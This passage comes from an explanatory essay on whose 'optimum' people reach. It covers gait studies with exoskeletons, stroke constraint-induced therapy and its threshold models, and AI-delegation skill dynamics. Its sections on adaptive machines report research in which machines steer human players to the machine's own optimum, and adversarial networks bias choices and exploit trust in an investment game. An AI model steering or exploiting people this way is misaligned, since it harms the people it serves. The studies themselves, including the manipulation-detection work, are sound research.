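- Mechanical effort, the total braking and push-off of both legs, was lowest at different patterns for different people, across almost the whole range.
- Perceived effort, which fifteen people rated, had no clear relation to the pattern at all.

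A score combining metabolic and mechanical effort was lowest near even steps, which people usually take. Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people may minimise some such combination. That is possible, but the two measures have equal weight only because the researchers standardised and added them. With enough freedom to choose measures and weights, researchers could make almost any habit look optimal.

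The fifteen people who rated their effort also walked freely for eight minutes after experiencing all seven patterns. They returned to near their normal symmetry, and the pattern they chose was not related to the least demanding one by any of the measures. Experiencing a less demanding gait didn't change how they walked, whereas the slow metronome tempos in the exoskeleton study did change how people walked. But eight minutes may not have been long enough. In *Using asymmetry to your advantage*, Sánchez, Simha and colleagues (2021) studied people walking for 45 minutes and describe them learning to accept help from the moving belts.

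McAllister and colleagues conclude in their 2025 review that saving energy is a primary goal in walking but not the only one. They cite experiments that changed which step width uses the least energy, and one that made uneven steps take less energy by linking them to the treadmill's speed. In each case, people moved towards the gait that used less energy. But people walking downhill use more energy than they need to, apparently to stay stable. People who had to choose between walking in a crouch and walking up a slope chose the slope even though it used more energy, perhaps because crouching tires particular muscles.

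Selinger co-wrote both the review and the main exoskeleton studies, but the review acknowledges that the outdoor and waist-force experiments gave less clear results. It also calls for experiments that measure how much extra energy people will use to gain stability or comfort or to save time. Without such measurements, we can't tell whether someone who stops short of the energy minimum has found their own optimum.

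Asking the walkers wouldn't settle this because, according to the review, people who adapt to the exoskeleton don't notice that they have changed their gait and can't describe their new preference. McAllister, Blair and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Energy optimization during walking involves implicit processing* by giving people a second task to do while they adapted.

Researchers also cannot infer the measure from the gait people end up with, because then every endpoint would be optimal by definition. The 2015 experiment avoids this problem better than most because the researchers chose energy as the measure in advance, moved the minimum in both directions, and found that people followed it each time.

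### When the device is switched off

In the 2015 study, people kept a shifted step frequency for some minutes after the researchers removed the resistance. In the 2019 study, they returned to their original frequency much faster, covering about two thirds of the way in 10.5 seconds. By the last three minutes, their average frequency was indistinguishable from the original. The device therefore changed the landscape only while it was on, and any hysteresis was brief.

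People made this return without a metronome or an instruction to explore, although most had needed guidance to leave the old gait. The incentive to return was weaker, so it can't explain the difference. In the formula above, a 1% change in step frequency is worth about 0.017 to someone at the old gait when the device turns on, but about 0.010 to someone near the new gait when it turns off.

A likelier explanation is that people recognised ordinary walking and remembered how to do it. Memory probably helped them return to a gait that suited them, whereas in the wrist experiment it kept people repeating a strenuous solution.

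The same quick return would be a problem for a therapist who wants a patient to keep a new way of walking. McAllister and colleagues found little evidence that training can more permanently change how much energy each gait takes, so that the gait the therapist wants would still take the least energy without the device.

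## Restraining the stronger arm after a stroke

A stroke often weakens one arm and leaves the other almost unaffected. Some patients keep avoiding the weaker arm after it has recovered enough to be useful, a habit that rehabilitation researchers call *learned non-use*. Constraint-induced movement therapy is meant to break this habit. The patient wears a padded mitt on the stronger hand for two weeks while training the weaker arm.

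In the exoskeleton experiments, people soon went back to their old gait when the device was off. But stroke patients often keep using the weaker arm more than they did before treatment for a year or longer after the mitt comes off the stronger arm. One explanation is that patients who use the weaker arm enough in everyday life get the practice they need to keep it skilled.

### From monkeys to the mitt

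In 1895 Mott and Sherrington reported that a monkey stops using a forelimb if surgeons cut the nerves that carry sensation from it, even though the nerves that move it are intact. Sherrington thought purposeful movement depended on spinal reflexes, which the operation had eliminated.

Edward Taub later showed that this couldn't be right. As Taub, Uswatte and Mark (2014), in *The functional significance of cortical reorganization*, recount, monkeys began to use the limb again if the experimenters restrained the good one for about a week, or trained the numb one in small steps. The movements were clumsy, but the monkeys could pick things up between thumb and forefinger. Most of them had gone more than six months without using the limb. (Franz had reported early in the century that immobilising a monkey's better limb sped up recovery, according to *Advances in Stroke Neurorehabilitation*, but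 Taub was the first to build a theory and a repeatable treatment on such results.)

Taub theorized that the monkeys had learned not to use the limb. According to Livingston-Thomas and Tasker (2013), in *Animal models of post-ischemic forced use rehabilitation*, early attempts with the injured limb fail or hurt, which discourages further attempts, while success with the good limb rewards relying on it. When the injured limb recovers, the animal doesn't find out, because it has stopped trying to use it.

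The therapy for people has four parts:

- **Restraint.** The patient wears the mitt for a target of 90% of waking hours, and a timer inside it records the actual time.
- **Intensive training.** On each weekday for two weeks the patient trains the weaker arm, for up to six hours a day in the largest trial.
- **Shaping.** The therapist sets a task that the patient can nearly do, gives frequent feedback and encouragement, and makes the task slightly harder as the patient improves.
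- **Transfer to daily life.** The patient signs a contract, keeps a diary and works out with the therapist how to get round obstacles at home. Weekly telephone calls continue for a month after treatment.

In the larger of two early trials at Taub's laboratory, patients whose strokes had happened years earlier increased their use of the weaker arm from 9% to 52% of what it had been before the stroke. They kept about 80% of the improvement for two years. Half of the eventual rise in use typically appears by the end of the first day, which is hard to explain by gains in strength or skill and suggests that the patients could already do more than they were doing.

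### A model with a threshold

*Stroke Rehabilitation Reaches a Threshold* (Han, Arbib and Schweighofer, 2008) simulates a person who reaches with either arm for targets arranged in a circle. The simulated person learns which arm to choose and how to move each arm better.

For the choice, the model uses reinforcement learning, as the model of the walkers did, but it stores a value Q (the expected reward) for each arm in each direction instead of a predicted cost. A reach earns a higher reward if it is accurate, with a bonus for using the arm on the same side as the target. The probability of choosing the right arm is

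1 / (1 + exp(−10(Q_right − Q_left))).

A person uses the right arm for 88% of reaches if its value is 0.2 higher than the left's, and for fewer than 1% if its value is 0.5 lower.

Each arm has 500 simulated neurons that move it, and each neuron pulls the arm in its own preferred direction. After every reach, one rule adjusts these preferred directions to reduce the error. A second rule turns them towards the direction the person was aiming for, so more neurons come to prefer the directions in which the arm often reaches, and fewer prefer the others.

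Han and colleagues simulated a stroke by deleting the right arm's neurons for a quarter of all directions. During 500 free reaches, the arm's accuracy recovered somewhat, but its early failures had lowered its value, so the person used it less and less, a pattern called learned non-use.

During therapy, the person could reach only with the weaker arm. They then made 3,000 reaches with whichever arm they chose. After 200 forced reaches, use of the weaker arm soon fell back to near zero. After 400 it held steady, and after 800 it was high and kept rising. The threshold was about 420 forced reaches. Above it, the person used the weaker arm often enough to improve it further, which raised its value and led to still more use. Below it, the person went back to relying on the stronger arm, neurons shifted to other movements, and the weaker arm became less accurate.

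The threshold appears only when all three kinds of learning are active. When the researchers switched off the rule that assigns neurons to frequently used directions, the arm kept improving after release no matter how little therapy it had received. The decline therefore depends partly on movements competing for the surviving neurons.

### How two weeks can have a lasting effect

In the landscape with two minima, the ground stayed the same while the person moved over it. Here practice changes the ground, because using an arm makes it cheaper to use. Hidaka, Han and colleagues (2012), in *Use It and Improve It or Lose It*, reduced this idea to two equations. Let F be the weaker arm's skill and U its use, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Every four months they change as follows:

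new F = (1 − w)F + wU

new U = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aF − b))).

In the first equation, skill drifts towards the current level of use at a rate w. In the second, a, which Hidaka and colleagues tentatively call confidence, measures how strongly skill encourages use, and b measures the pull of the good arm.

Suppose a = 8 and b = 4. Skill and use can then stay constant at about 0.02, 0.5 or 0.98, but 0.5 is unstable. If therapy leaves one patient with both at 0.4, use falls to 0.31 at the next step, skill follows, and both end up near 0.02. If therapy leaves another patient with both at 0.6, use rises to 0.69, skill follows, and both end up near 0.98. This happens even though the two patients have the same values of a, b and w and the good arm is equally available to both. Models of people who hand work to AI systems also have two stable levels of skill, for similar reasons.

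### Results of the EXCITE trial

The main clinical evidence comes from EXCITE, a trial at seven American institutions. Wolf, Winstein and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of Constraint-Induced Movement Therapy on Upper Extremity Function*, assigned 222 people at random to the therapy or to usual care. All had had a first stroke three to nine months earlier and could still move the wrist and fingers a little. These were the results after a year:

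| Measure | Therapy: before → after | Usual care: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on test tasks | 19.3 → 9.3 seconds | 24.0 → 17.7 seconds |
| Reported use of the weaker arm (0 to 5) | 1.21 → 2.13 | 1.15 → 1.65 |

The difference in reported use was 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.80. About a quarter of the participants did not return for the final test. If none of them had changed since the start, the difference would be 0.33 and the interval would just include zero. By the final test, observers' ratings of movement quality in videos of the test tasks did not differ significantly between the groups.

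The usual-care patients in the trial got much less training than the others. Fewer than half of them had any treatment during the year, and Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that usual care might work as well if patients got as much of it.

Some of this doubt remains in later reviews. *Timing and Dose of Constraint-Induced Movement Therapy after Stroke* (2023) pooled the available trials and found that the therapy improved arm function more than traditional rehabilitation did, with the clearest gains in daily use among long-term patients. But such a comparison isolates the method's effect only if both groups train for the same number of hours. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *The effect and safety of constraint-induced movement therapy for post-stroke motor dysfunction*, still describe the therapy's effectiveness as controversial.

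The mitt may not matter much. Taub and colleagues call restraint the least important of the four parts and say therapists can do without it if they arrange the training well. In their experience, leaving out shaping or, especially, the transfer to daily life makes the results worse. If so, the patient needs enough successful practice with the weaker arm, and restraining the stronger one is just one way to get it.

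### Is there a threshold in real patients?

Schweighofer and colleagues (2009), in *A Functional Threshold for Long-Term Use of Hand and Arm Function*, looked for the threshold in the EXCITE data. They compared patients' arm function just after therapy with the change in their use of the arm over the following year. Use rose on average in patients who scored above 3.5 on a 0-to-5 scale of function, and fell in those who scored below it. About two thirds of the patients above the threshold improved.

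The model predicts this pattern, but it is a correlation. Patients with better arms may have had milder strokes, more energy or more help at home, and any of these could explain why they improved. The threshold is also an average for the group, so a therapist can't use it to determine when a particular patient may safely stop.

Hidaka and colleagues followed 48 of the EXCITE patients for two years after therapy. Use rose in 14 of them, fell in 12 and showed no clear trend in 22. A patient who has reached a stable level should show no trend, but so should a patient with no threshold. For 27 of the 48, an equation in which use affects later skill fitted better than one in which skill depends only on earlier skill. The second equation fitted better for one patient, and neither fitted clearly better for the other 20.

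They also fitted the equations to patients who had waited a year for therapy. The average of a rose from 2.95 before therapy to 4.58 after it, while b hardly changed (2.21 and 2.10). With either set of averages, the equations have only one stable level, at about 0.14 before therapy and about 0.87 after it. On these figures, therapy removes the low stable level by making the patient readier to use the arm at any given level of skill, rather than by pushing the patient over a threshold. The estimates are rough, since the one for a comes from just 22 people, and the long-run levels are too neat to be forecasts. But the equations can have two stable levels only if a is above 4, so many patients may have no threshold to cross.

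Ballester, Winstein and Schweighofer (2022), in *Virtuous and Vicious Cycles of Arm Use and Function Post-stroke*, review other evidence for the threshold. In one experiment, rats recovered skilled reaching after a stroke if they could practise as much as they liked, but not if the researchers limited their practice. In the DOSE trial, which gave patients 0, 15, 30 or 60 hours of therapy, those who already used the arm a good deal kept increasing their use over the next six months. Two of the three reviewers helped run both EXCITE re-analyses and one helped devise the original model, so much of the support comes from a single group.

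Wearable sensors can measure hand use without relying on patients' reports. *Magnetically Counting Hand Movements* (2021) describes a wristband that counts hand movements at home. Most people with low scores on a dexterity test produced no more counts than the device registers by mistake. This supports the idea that people need a certain level of skill before they use the hand, but measurements from one point in time cannot show whether use and skill then raise each other.

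Another sensor study suggests that the threshold depends on the task. Among 30 patients, use of the weaker arm alone rose with motor score only in the 16 who scored above 50 out of 66. Use of both arms together rose steadily across the whole range of scores, from about 10% of the time to 40%. A patient whose weaker arm is too impaired to use alone may still use it to steady a jar.

The downward half of the cycle has less support. In *Computational neurorehabilitation*, Reinkensmeyer, Burdet and colleagues, including Schweighofer (2016), found it plausible that people lose control of an arm they don't use, as musicians get rusty without practice, but knew of no research documenting the loss. They also objected that patients in the Han model either recover fully or not at all, whereas real recovery comes in degrees.

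Han and colleagues proposed a direct test that would also be useful in the clinic. The therapist gives a short course of training, measures how much the patient uses the arm, waits several weeks without training and measures again. If use has risen, the patient is above the threshold and therapy can stop. If use has fallen or is still low, the patient gets another course. Each pause is a small release that shows whether arm use rises or falls without training, before therapy ends for good.

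### Whose optimum does the patient reach?

If the threshold exists, the therapist chooses which of two lasting states to aim for. Most patients also want to use the weaker arm again. They agree to the therapy in advance and must cooperate for it to work, but it is harder to say whether their consent is enough to rule out steering.

Leaving the good arm free also influences which arm a patient learns to use. Steven Wolf, who led EXCITE, told Emory Report that stroke rehabilitation had often focused on teaching patients to rely on the stronger limb even when they could still use the weaker one, which created "a learned disuse". A patient who stopped trying the weaker arm in the first weeks is judging it by failures that may no longer be relevant. Like the walkers who hadn't searched, this patient may only need a clear experience of something better.

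Still, relying on the good arm can be the better solution. According to Han and colleagues, more than half of patients with severe weakness recover the use of their upper limbs solely by compensating with the less affected one. Reinkensmeyer and colleagues call compensation a new solution that is "potentially" a local minimum, which leaves open that it is sometimes the best one available. In the Han model, too, the good arm is the better choice if the accuracy the weaker arm loses to the damage outweighs the bonus for using the nearer arm. That bonus is an assumption about comfort.

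The therapy is also demanding for patients. Its standard form takes 35 hours of individual sessions, according to *Synchronous Home-Based Telerehabilitation of the Upper Extremity Following Stroke* (2025). Ballester and colleagues write that patients often dislike the mitt, and that it prevents two-handed tasks, which make up most of what people do with their arms. They estimate that the therapy suits only about 15% of stroke patients.

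Taub and colleagues put the figure at half or more of long-term patients with movement problems. They have also treated people whose affected hand was initially useless and clenched, adding splints and electrical stimulation to the usual programme. These patients did not regain a normal hand, but they could hold a sheet of paper still while writing with the other hand, or grip a tube of toothpaste while unscrewing the cap. For someone who lives alone, these modest gains may be worth two weeks of hard work.

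Patients presumably judge their recovery by more than how often they move the arm. In EXCITE, patients reported less difficulty with the hand, but the therapy had no detectable effect on the other areas of health and daily life in the questionnaire. Wolf and colleagues mention a small study of long-term patients that found lasting improvements in communication and social life, and suggest that the time since the stroke or cultural differences may explain the difference in results. On the EXCITE results alone, someone who cares mainly about getting dressed quickly and seeing friends could reasonably decline the therapy.

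Continued use of the weaker arm after the mitt comes off doesn't prove that the patient prefers the new arrangement, since people in the wrist experiment kept repeating a strenuous solution that they had used at first only because they were made to. The stroke patients have a better reason to continue, because the weaker arm has become faster. But they can't easily compare the two arrangements afterwards, since practice has improved one and the other may have worsened.

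Some researchers try to increase use of the weaker arm without putting a mitt on the stronger one. Rubio Ballester, Maier and colleagues (2016), in *Counteracting learned non-use in chronic stroke patients with reinforcement-induced movement therapy*, had 18 patients play movement games on a screen for half an hour a day over six weeks. For nine of them, the computer made the weaker arm's movements look longer and more accurate than they were. Both groups improved, but only the nine who saw exaggerated movements were still gaining at the 12-week follow-up.

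Exaggerating the movements is much easier on patients than a mitt, but its influence is less visible. Ballester and colleagues report that participants in a related experiment did not notice the manipulation and credited themselves with the success. Patients know that a mitt limits what they can do, whereas the exaggerated movements give them a belief about their own arm that is false at first. The belief may come true if it leads to enough practice, but a patient who stays below the threshold would be left with a mistaken idea of what the arm can do.

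## Games against a machine that adapts to the player

The experimenters and therapists in the earlier cases mostly chose their restrictions in advance, but a machine can adjust its behaviour many times a second in response to what the person does. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden studied this with a simple computer game in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025). Players moved a cursor to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar's size also depended on a number chosen by a machine, which had its own aim that the players couldn't see.

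Where the players ended up depended on how the machine adapted. Two ways of adapting were good for the players. Another led them to the machine's optimum, even though they kept responding to the machine about as well as anyone could.

### The rules of the game

The player chooses a number h between −1 and 1, and the machine chooses a number m. The player's cost is

½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125,

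and the machine's cost is

½m² + h² − hm.

The player's cost falls to zero at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's at h = 0 and m = 0. Neither can reach its own zero-cost point alone, because each controls only one of the two numbers.

Players saw the bar, whose height was the square root of their cost, but they didn't see m. Chasnov and colleagues recruited 20 people online for each of three experiments and paid each person $2 for 10 to 14 minutes, however well they did.

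### Four places where the game can settle

Game theorists call an outcome an *equilibrium* if neither side has a reason to move away from it. Whether a side has such a reason depends on what it expects the other to do, so one game can have several kinds of equilibrium.

At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither side can lower its cost by changing its number while the other's stays the same. The player's best choice for any fixed m is h = m/3 − 2/15, and the machine's best choice for any fixed h is m = h. Both equations hold only at h = m = −0.2, so this is the only Nash equilibrium.

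At a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one side leads and takes the other's reply into account. If the player knows that the machine always matches h, the player's cost becomes (2/5)h² − (4/25)h + 12/125, which is lowest at h = 0.2.

In a *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*, each side also has a belief about how far the other's number will move when its own does. Each chooses what is best given that belief, and both beliefs are correct.

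In a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader commits to a rule for responding to the other side instead of to a fixed number. It picks the rule so that the other side's best choice is the one the leader prefers. For example, an employer might add 50p to a pension for every pound an employee saves. Employees save whatever amount is best for them under the rule, and the employer can adjust the 50p until they save the amount it wants.

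The cost formulas give the following values:

| Outcome | h | m | Player's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, player leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, machine leading | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

### Fast adaptation and conjectures helped the player

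In the simplest version, the machine adapted by *gradient descent*, which means taking small steps in whichever direction lowers its cost. Sixty times a second it moved a fraction α of the way from its present number towards the player's:

new m = (1 − α)m + αh.

Players faced each of seven values of α twice, in random order, for 40 seconds at a time. The researchers held the machine at −0.2 when α = 0, and it matched the player at once when α = 1. The software also swapped left and right at random between trials, so that players couldn't simply remember a good position.

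When the machine did not adapt, players settled near −0.2, the Nash equilibrium. As it adapted faster, they moved towards 0.2, where their own cost is much lower and the machine's is the same.

A faster machine helps because it lets players see the full effect of their moves. Suppose both numbers are at −0.2 and the player moves to the right. If the machine follows immediately, the player sees the bar shrink and keeps going. If it lags, the bar grows at first, and the player has reason to go back. With α = 0.003, the machine takes five to six seconds to cover about two thirds of the distance.

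A second group of 20 played against a machine that tried to predict their responses. It used the rule m = Lh plus a constant and played trials in pairs, changing only the constant between the two trials in each pair. By comparing the player's choices in the two trials, it estimated how much h changed when m changed. It then calculated the value of L that would be best for it if the player kept responding the same way.

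The machine started at L = 1, where the theory predicts that h will fall by 0.2 for each unit that m rises. The machine's best reply to that response is L = 1.17. But players respond differently to the new rule, so the machine has to estimate their response again. The process converges at about L = 1.35, where the player's cost has fallen from 0.080 to 0.060 and the machine's has more than doubled, even though each step lowered the machine's cost according to its own estimate. In the experiment, the players' responses ended close to the predicted pattern, though h stopped a little short of the predicted value.

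### Adjusting the rule moved players to the machine's optimum

For a third group, the machine again used the rule m = Lh, but now it evaluated each value of L only by the cost it ended up with. We can predict the result in two steps.

Start with the player, who faces a fixed L. Replacing m with Lh in the player's cost gives

½(1 − (2/3)L + (7/15)L²)h² + (2/15 − (22/75)L)h + 12/125.

Setting the slope to zero gives the player's best choice:

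h = (22L − 10) / (35L² − 50L + 75).

The machine's cost under the same rule is (½L² − L + 1)h². The part in brackets is never less than ½, so the cost is zero only if h is zero. The player's best choice is zero when 22L = 10, or L = 5/11.

| L | Player's best h | Player's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.089 | 0.009 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.095 | 0.002 |
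| 5/11 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.13 | 0.087 | 0.018 |

The machine adjusted L without using this algebra or the player's cost formula. It played one 20-second trial with the current L and another with a slightly different L, compared its own costs, and moved L in the direction that lowered them. At L = 1, its cost rises by 0.06 per unit of L, so it lowered L by twice that amount, to 0.88. By the tenth round, the calculation gives an L of about 0.47, close to 5/11.

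Players moved as the theory predicted, from near 0.2 to near 0. By the end, neither their choices nor the machine's costs differed significantly from the machine's optimum, though the p-values were only just above 0.05. This is weak evidence that players reached that optimum, and it may be weaker than it looks because the sample may be smaller than reported. The paper gives the number of players as 20, but the t-values for this experiment are about three times the matching effect sizes, which fits 10 players. In the conjecture experiment, the ratio is about 4.4, which fits 20. Players did clearly leave their starting point, since their final choices were 2.5 standard deviations from the Stackelberg equilibrium.

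The researchers repeated the experiment with nine different targets for the machine and with cost formulas of a different shape. Players again moved to the machine's optimum.

### Steering without a trap

In the landscape with two minima, the assistant needed a barrier to keep the person at a worse option, but this game has none. At L = 5/11 the player's cost is 0.096 + 0.397h², which has a single minimum at h = 0. A player who tried every cursor position would correctly return to zero.

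The rule restricts the player by tying each value of h to a particular m. The player can still choose any h but can no longer reach most combinations of h and m. Every rule of the form m = Lh includes the machine's optimum, because a player who chooses h = 0 gets m = 0. The player can therefore always get a cost of 0.096, and under every rule except L = 5/11 some other choice gives a lower cost. This makes L = 5/11, the best rule of this form for the machine, the worst for a player who responds well.

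Path dependence is also unnecessary for the machine to determine where players end up. When the researchers started the machine at L = 0 instead of L = 1, players reached the same endpoint from the other side. The machine's cost function determined that endpoint, so it isn't reassuring that players reached it from both starting points.

Chasnov and colleagues did not measure any effect after release, since every trial included the machine. The theory predicts no hysteresis. If the machine had stopped responding and stayed at 0, the best choice would have been −0.13, and players could have found it by moving the cursor a little. In the gradient-descent experiment, players met fast and slow machines in random order, and their choices followed the current machine closely, so any carry-over between trials can't have been very strong. But a random order would spread a habit like the one in the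 wrist experiment evenly over the conditions rather than remove it.

The player's own optimum is also harder to define here, because the bar depends on m and so there is no version of the game without a machine to compare with. The player's cost at the machine's optimum is higher than where this group started (0.096 against 0.080), but lower than it would be against a machine that stayed fixed at −0.2 (0.144). Someone who had just played against the fixed machine would probably welcome the one that steers them. The loss is also hard to see, since a rise from 0.080 to 0.096 makes the bar less than 10% taller.

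The machine's success depended on the player treating each rule as fixed and choosing the best reply to it. A player could have done better by keeping h at 0.2 whatever the bar did. The machine's cost would then be 0.04 × (½L² − L + 1), which is lowest at L = 1, so the machine would stay at its starting rule and the player's cost would stay at 0.080. Telling players the current L would not have been enough to prompt this, since 0 was already their best reply to L = 5/11. They would have needed to know that their replies were determining the next L. One participant in the gradient-descent experiment commented that the task was "abusable if you kept your cursor still".

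Chasnov and colleagues point out that a player can reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning about how it learns, but that the machine could then account for this reasoning, and so on without end. They saw no sign of this escalation in their experiments.

### Showing players more of their costs

If players know too little, one possible remedy is to show them more. Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, with a machine that used gradient descent. The player and the machine now each chose two numbers. One group of 30 players saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. Another 30 saw a seven-by-seven grid of dots around the cursor, in which lighter dots marked nearby positions with lower costs.

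Both groups played near the Nash equilibrium when the machine adapted slowly and near the Stackelberg equilibrium when it adapted quickly. But the group with the grid stayed closer to the Nash equilibrium, which is again the worse of the two for the player in this game.

The grid correctly showed how good each nearby position would be if the machine stayed where it was. But the machine moved whenever the player did, so someone who followed the lighter dots failed to account for its response. The group with the circle had to learn by trial and error what happened when they moved, including how the machine responded.

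Part of the difference may come from the machine's speed rather than the displays. The software took 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the grid. If the machine updated once per sample, as the published algorithm implies, the same α made it 2.5 times slower with the grid, and a slower machine also moves players towards the Nash equilibrium. With α = 0.001, the machine would need about 17 seconds to cover two thirds of the distance with the circle and about 42 with the grid, but trials lasted only 25 seconds.

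### Machines trained to bias people's choices

The bar game is smooth and gives players constant feedback. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, steered people in three tasks made up of separate choices. They first trained a neural network on records of ordinary play to simulate how people behave in a task. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to influence the simulated people, and finally used it on real people.

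In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent for each smiley face. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, and its goal was to make people favour one of them. The 157 participants chose that square 70% of the time.

The adversary did this through timing. It rewarded the target square when it predicted that the person would choose that square, and used up the other square's rewards when it predicted that they wouldn't. Some simulated people tended to try the other square once, get nothing and go back, so the adversary placed a reward there just after they had left. Like the careful helper, it prevented useful exploration. People could try either square at any time, but their trials were mostly uninformative.

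It isn't clear that the adversary's steering cost anyone money. People were paid according to the rewards they collected. Someone who always chose the target would collect its 25 rewards, and someone who chose by tossing a coin would also collect 25 on average.

In the second task, people pressed a key when they saw one shape and held back when they saw another, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about how the person was doing. People made an average of 11.7 errors with the adversary's order, slightly more than the 9.5 they made with a random order.

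The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, the person received 20 units and could pass any amount to the adversary. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. With 209 participants, it earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random. The researchers used the same method to train another adversary to make the two sides' earnings as equal as possible, and with 155 participants it reduced the gap.

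The adversary's success depends on a good model of the people involved. In simulations of the two-squares task, the adversary trained on human data reached 76.4% against simulated humans but only 55.2% against a standard learning algorithm. An adversary trained on that algorithm reached 58.1% against simulated humans. Companies that hold long records of their users' choices already have the kind of data needed to build such a model.

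In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues looked for the traces such an adversary leaves. They fitted a very small network to people's choices and examined the preference it settles at when the same choice and outcome keep repeating. For repeated unrewarded choices of one option, this preference moved from −0.24 to +1.11 log-odds under an adversary. They propose monitoring such shifts to detect manipulation, and report that 36% of people were resistant.

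However, the two published versions of their abstract differ on what the adversary does. According to one, it reshapes the whole landscape of a person's decisions, while according to the other, it changes only particular parts and leaves the response to rewarded choices unaffected. Both report that people's starting preferences predict how susceptible they are, with a correlation of −0.60. If susceptibility means the change from the starting preference, random error in measuring that preference would by itself produce some negative correlation.

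### How far do the games generalize?

The bar game is a clean test because the researchers assigned each player's measure in advance, so we know each player's best choice and can check whether they made it. But the players had no stake in the bar beyond following the instructions, and they couldn't leave, complain or refuse to deal with the machine. The results therefore show that a machine can steer people pursuing an assigned goal, but not that it could steer people pursuing something they care about, who may resist more.

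Isa and colleagues found that the machine's speed also has an effect when choices have more dimensions, both with two-dimensional choices and in a simulation with 64 numbers for the player and 128 for the machine. Steering by a rule works only if the machine controls something the player cares about. At the machine's optimum, a small increase in h raises the player's cost by 2/15 per unit, and a small increase in m lowers it by 22/75 per unit. The two effects cancel if m moves by 5/11 as much as h, which is why L = 5/11 works. If the player's cost did not depend on m, no value of L would have any effect. If it depended on m only slightly, the machine would need a very steep rule.

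People also settle at game-theoretic equilibria when they are trying to minimize physical effort. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, had pairs of people play the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game through forces they could feel. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The pairs mostly ended at Nash equilibria. People who played both sides themselves, one with each hand, found the cooperative solution.

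*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (Hafs, Farr and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with a machine and an unassigned cost. Participants followed a moving target by bending one wrist, which was attached to a robot carrying a one-kilogram load. The robot continually estimated how much the person cared about accuracy compared with effort and chose its force accordingly. It mainly aimed to save its own effort when a setting called λ was 0, and the person's when λ was 1.

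Twenty people did two trials of two minutes each at each of four settings. As the setting rose, people contributed less force and the robot contributed more, while tracking accuracy hardly changed. The experimenter could therefore choose how hard people worked without giving them new instructions. At the three lower settings, people who contributed more than average at one setting also tended to do so at the others. This pattern disappeared at the highest setting, λ = 1, and Hafs and colleagues suggest that people became more alike because the robot had taken the lead.

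The robot's estimate of how much weight people gave to accuracy fell as λ rose. If the estimate captured a person's own stable measure, it should not have changed with λ. Perhaps people cared less about accuracy when the robot did most of the work, or perhaps the estimate mixes up what people want with how they respond to a helpful partner. The aims an assistant infers from a person's behaviour may therefore reflect the assistant's own influence on that behaviour. The model also underestimated how hard people pushed.

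None of these experiments shows whether machine-shaped behaviour lasts. Some evidence comes from *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, in which groups of people learned to solve a problem over several generations. In some groups, the first generation after the start learned from machine players. Three generations later, people in those groups still chose machine-like moves more often than people in all-human groups. They may have kept these moves because they were better, not because the machine steered them. One person who found the optimal strategy independently also played more like the machine, as did the people who came afterwards.

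A direct test would compare people's unassisted performance before and after they use the machine. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) measures learning this way in people practising parking and racing in a driving simulator, and separately measures how well they drive with the assistance on. The hypothesis is that assistance designed around what a learner is ready to learn can teach about as much as practising alone, and more than a system that blends its own steering with the driver's. The measures are separate because a machine can improve joint performance while the person's own skill stays the same or declines.

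## Handing work to an AI system: two long-run levels of skill

A person who hands tasks to an AI system gets less practice at them. If their own work gets worse as a result, they have reason to hand over more, which leaves them even less practice. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this loop. In the model, almost everyone ends up either fully skilled and working alone, or without the skill and delegating everything.

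Stroke patients may face a similar threshold, but their therapist restricts what they can do. The AI in this model influences which long-run level of skill people reach without restricting them, just by being available and doing good work.

### The two equations

The model describes someone who does many similar tasks, such as a student solving problems or a programmer fixing bugs. Let s be the person's skill and a the AI's skill, both between 0 and 1, and let p be the share of tasks the person delegates. The average error is (1 − s)² on tasks the person does and (1 − a)² on tasks the AI does. Skill and delegation then change as follows:

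rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − dps]

rate of change of p = kp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − s) represents learning from practice, which is greater when the person does more of the tasks and has more left to learn. The term dps represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks delegated and the skill there is to lose, and d sets its strength. The factor s(1 − s) keeps skill between 0 and 1 by slowing its change near either end. A skill of 0 stands for whatever ability the person falls back to without practice, which need not be complete helplessness.

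The bracket in the second equation is the person's error minus the AI's, so the person delegates more when the AI does better than they do and less when it does worse. The number k sets how quickly delegation changes relative to skill. The person compares only current results and doesn't consider how delegating today will affect their skill later.

### Fixed and adaptive delegation

Huang and Vishnoi's default values are a = 0.5, d = 2 and k = 3. Suppose first that a person always delegates 30% of tasks. Their skill, s, settles at about 0.54, where learning balances forgetting (0.7(1 − s) = 0.6s). They reach this level whether they start as a beginner or an expert, so there is no path dependence.

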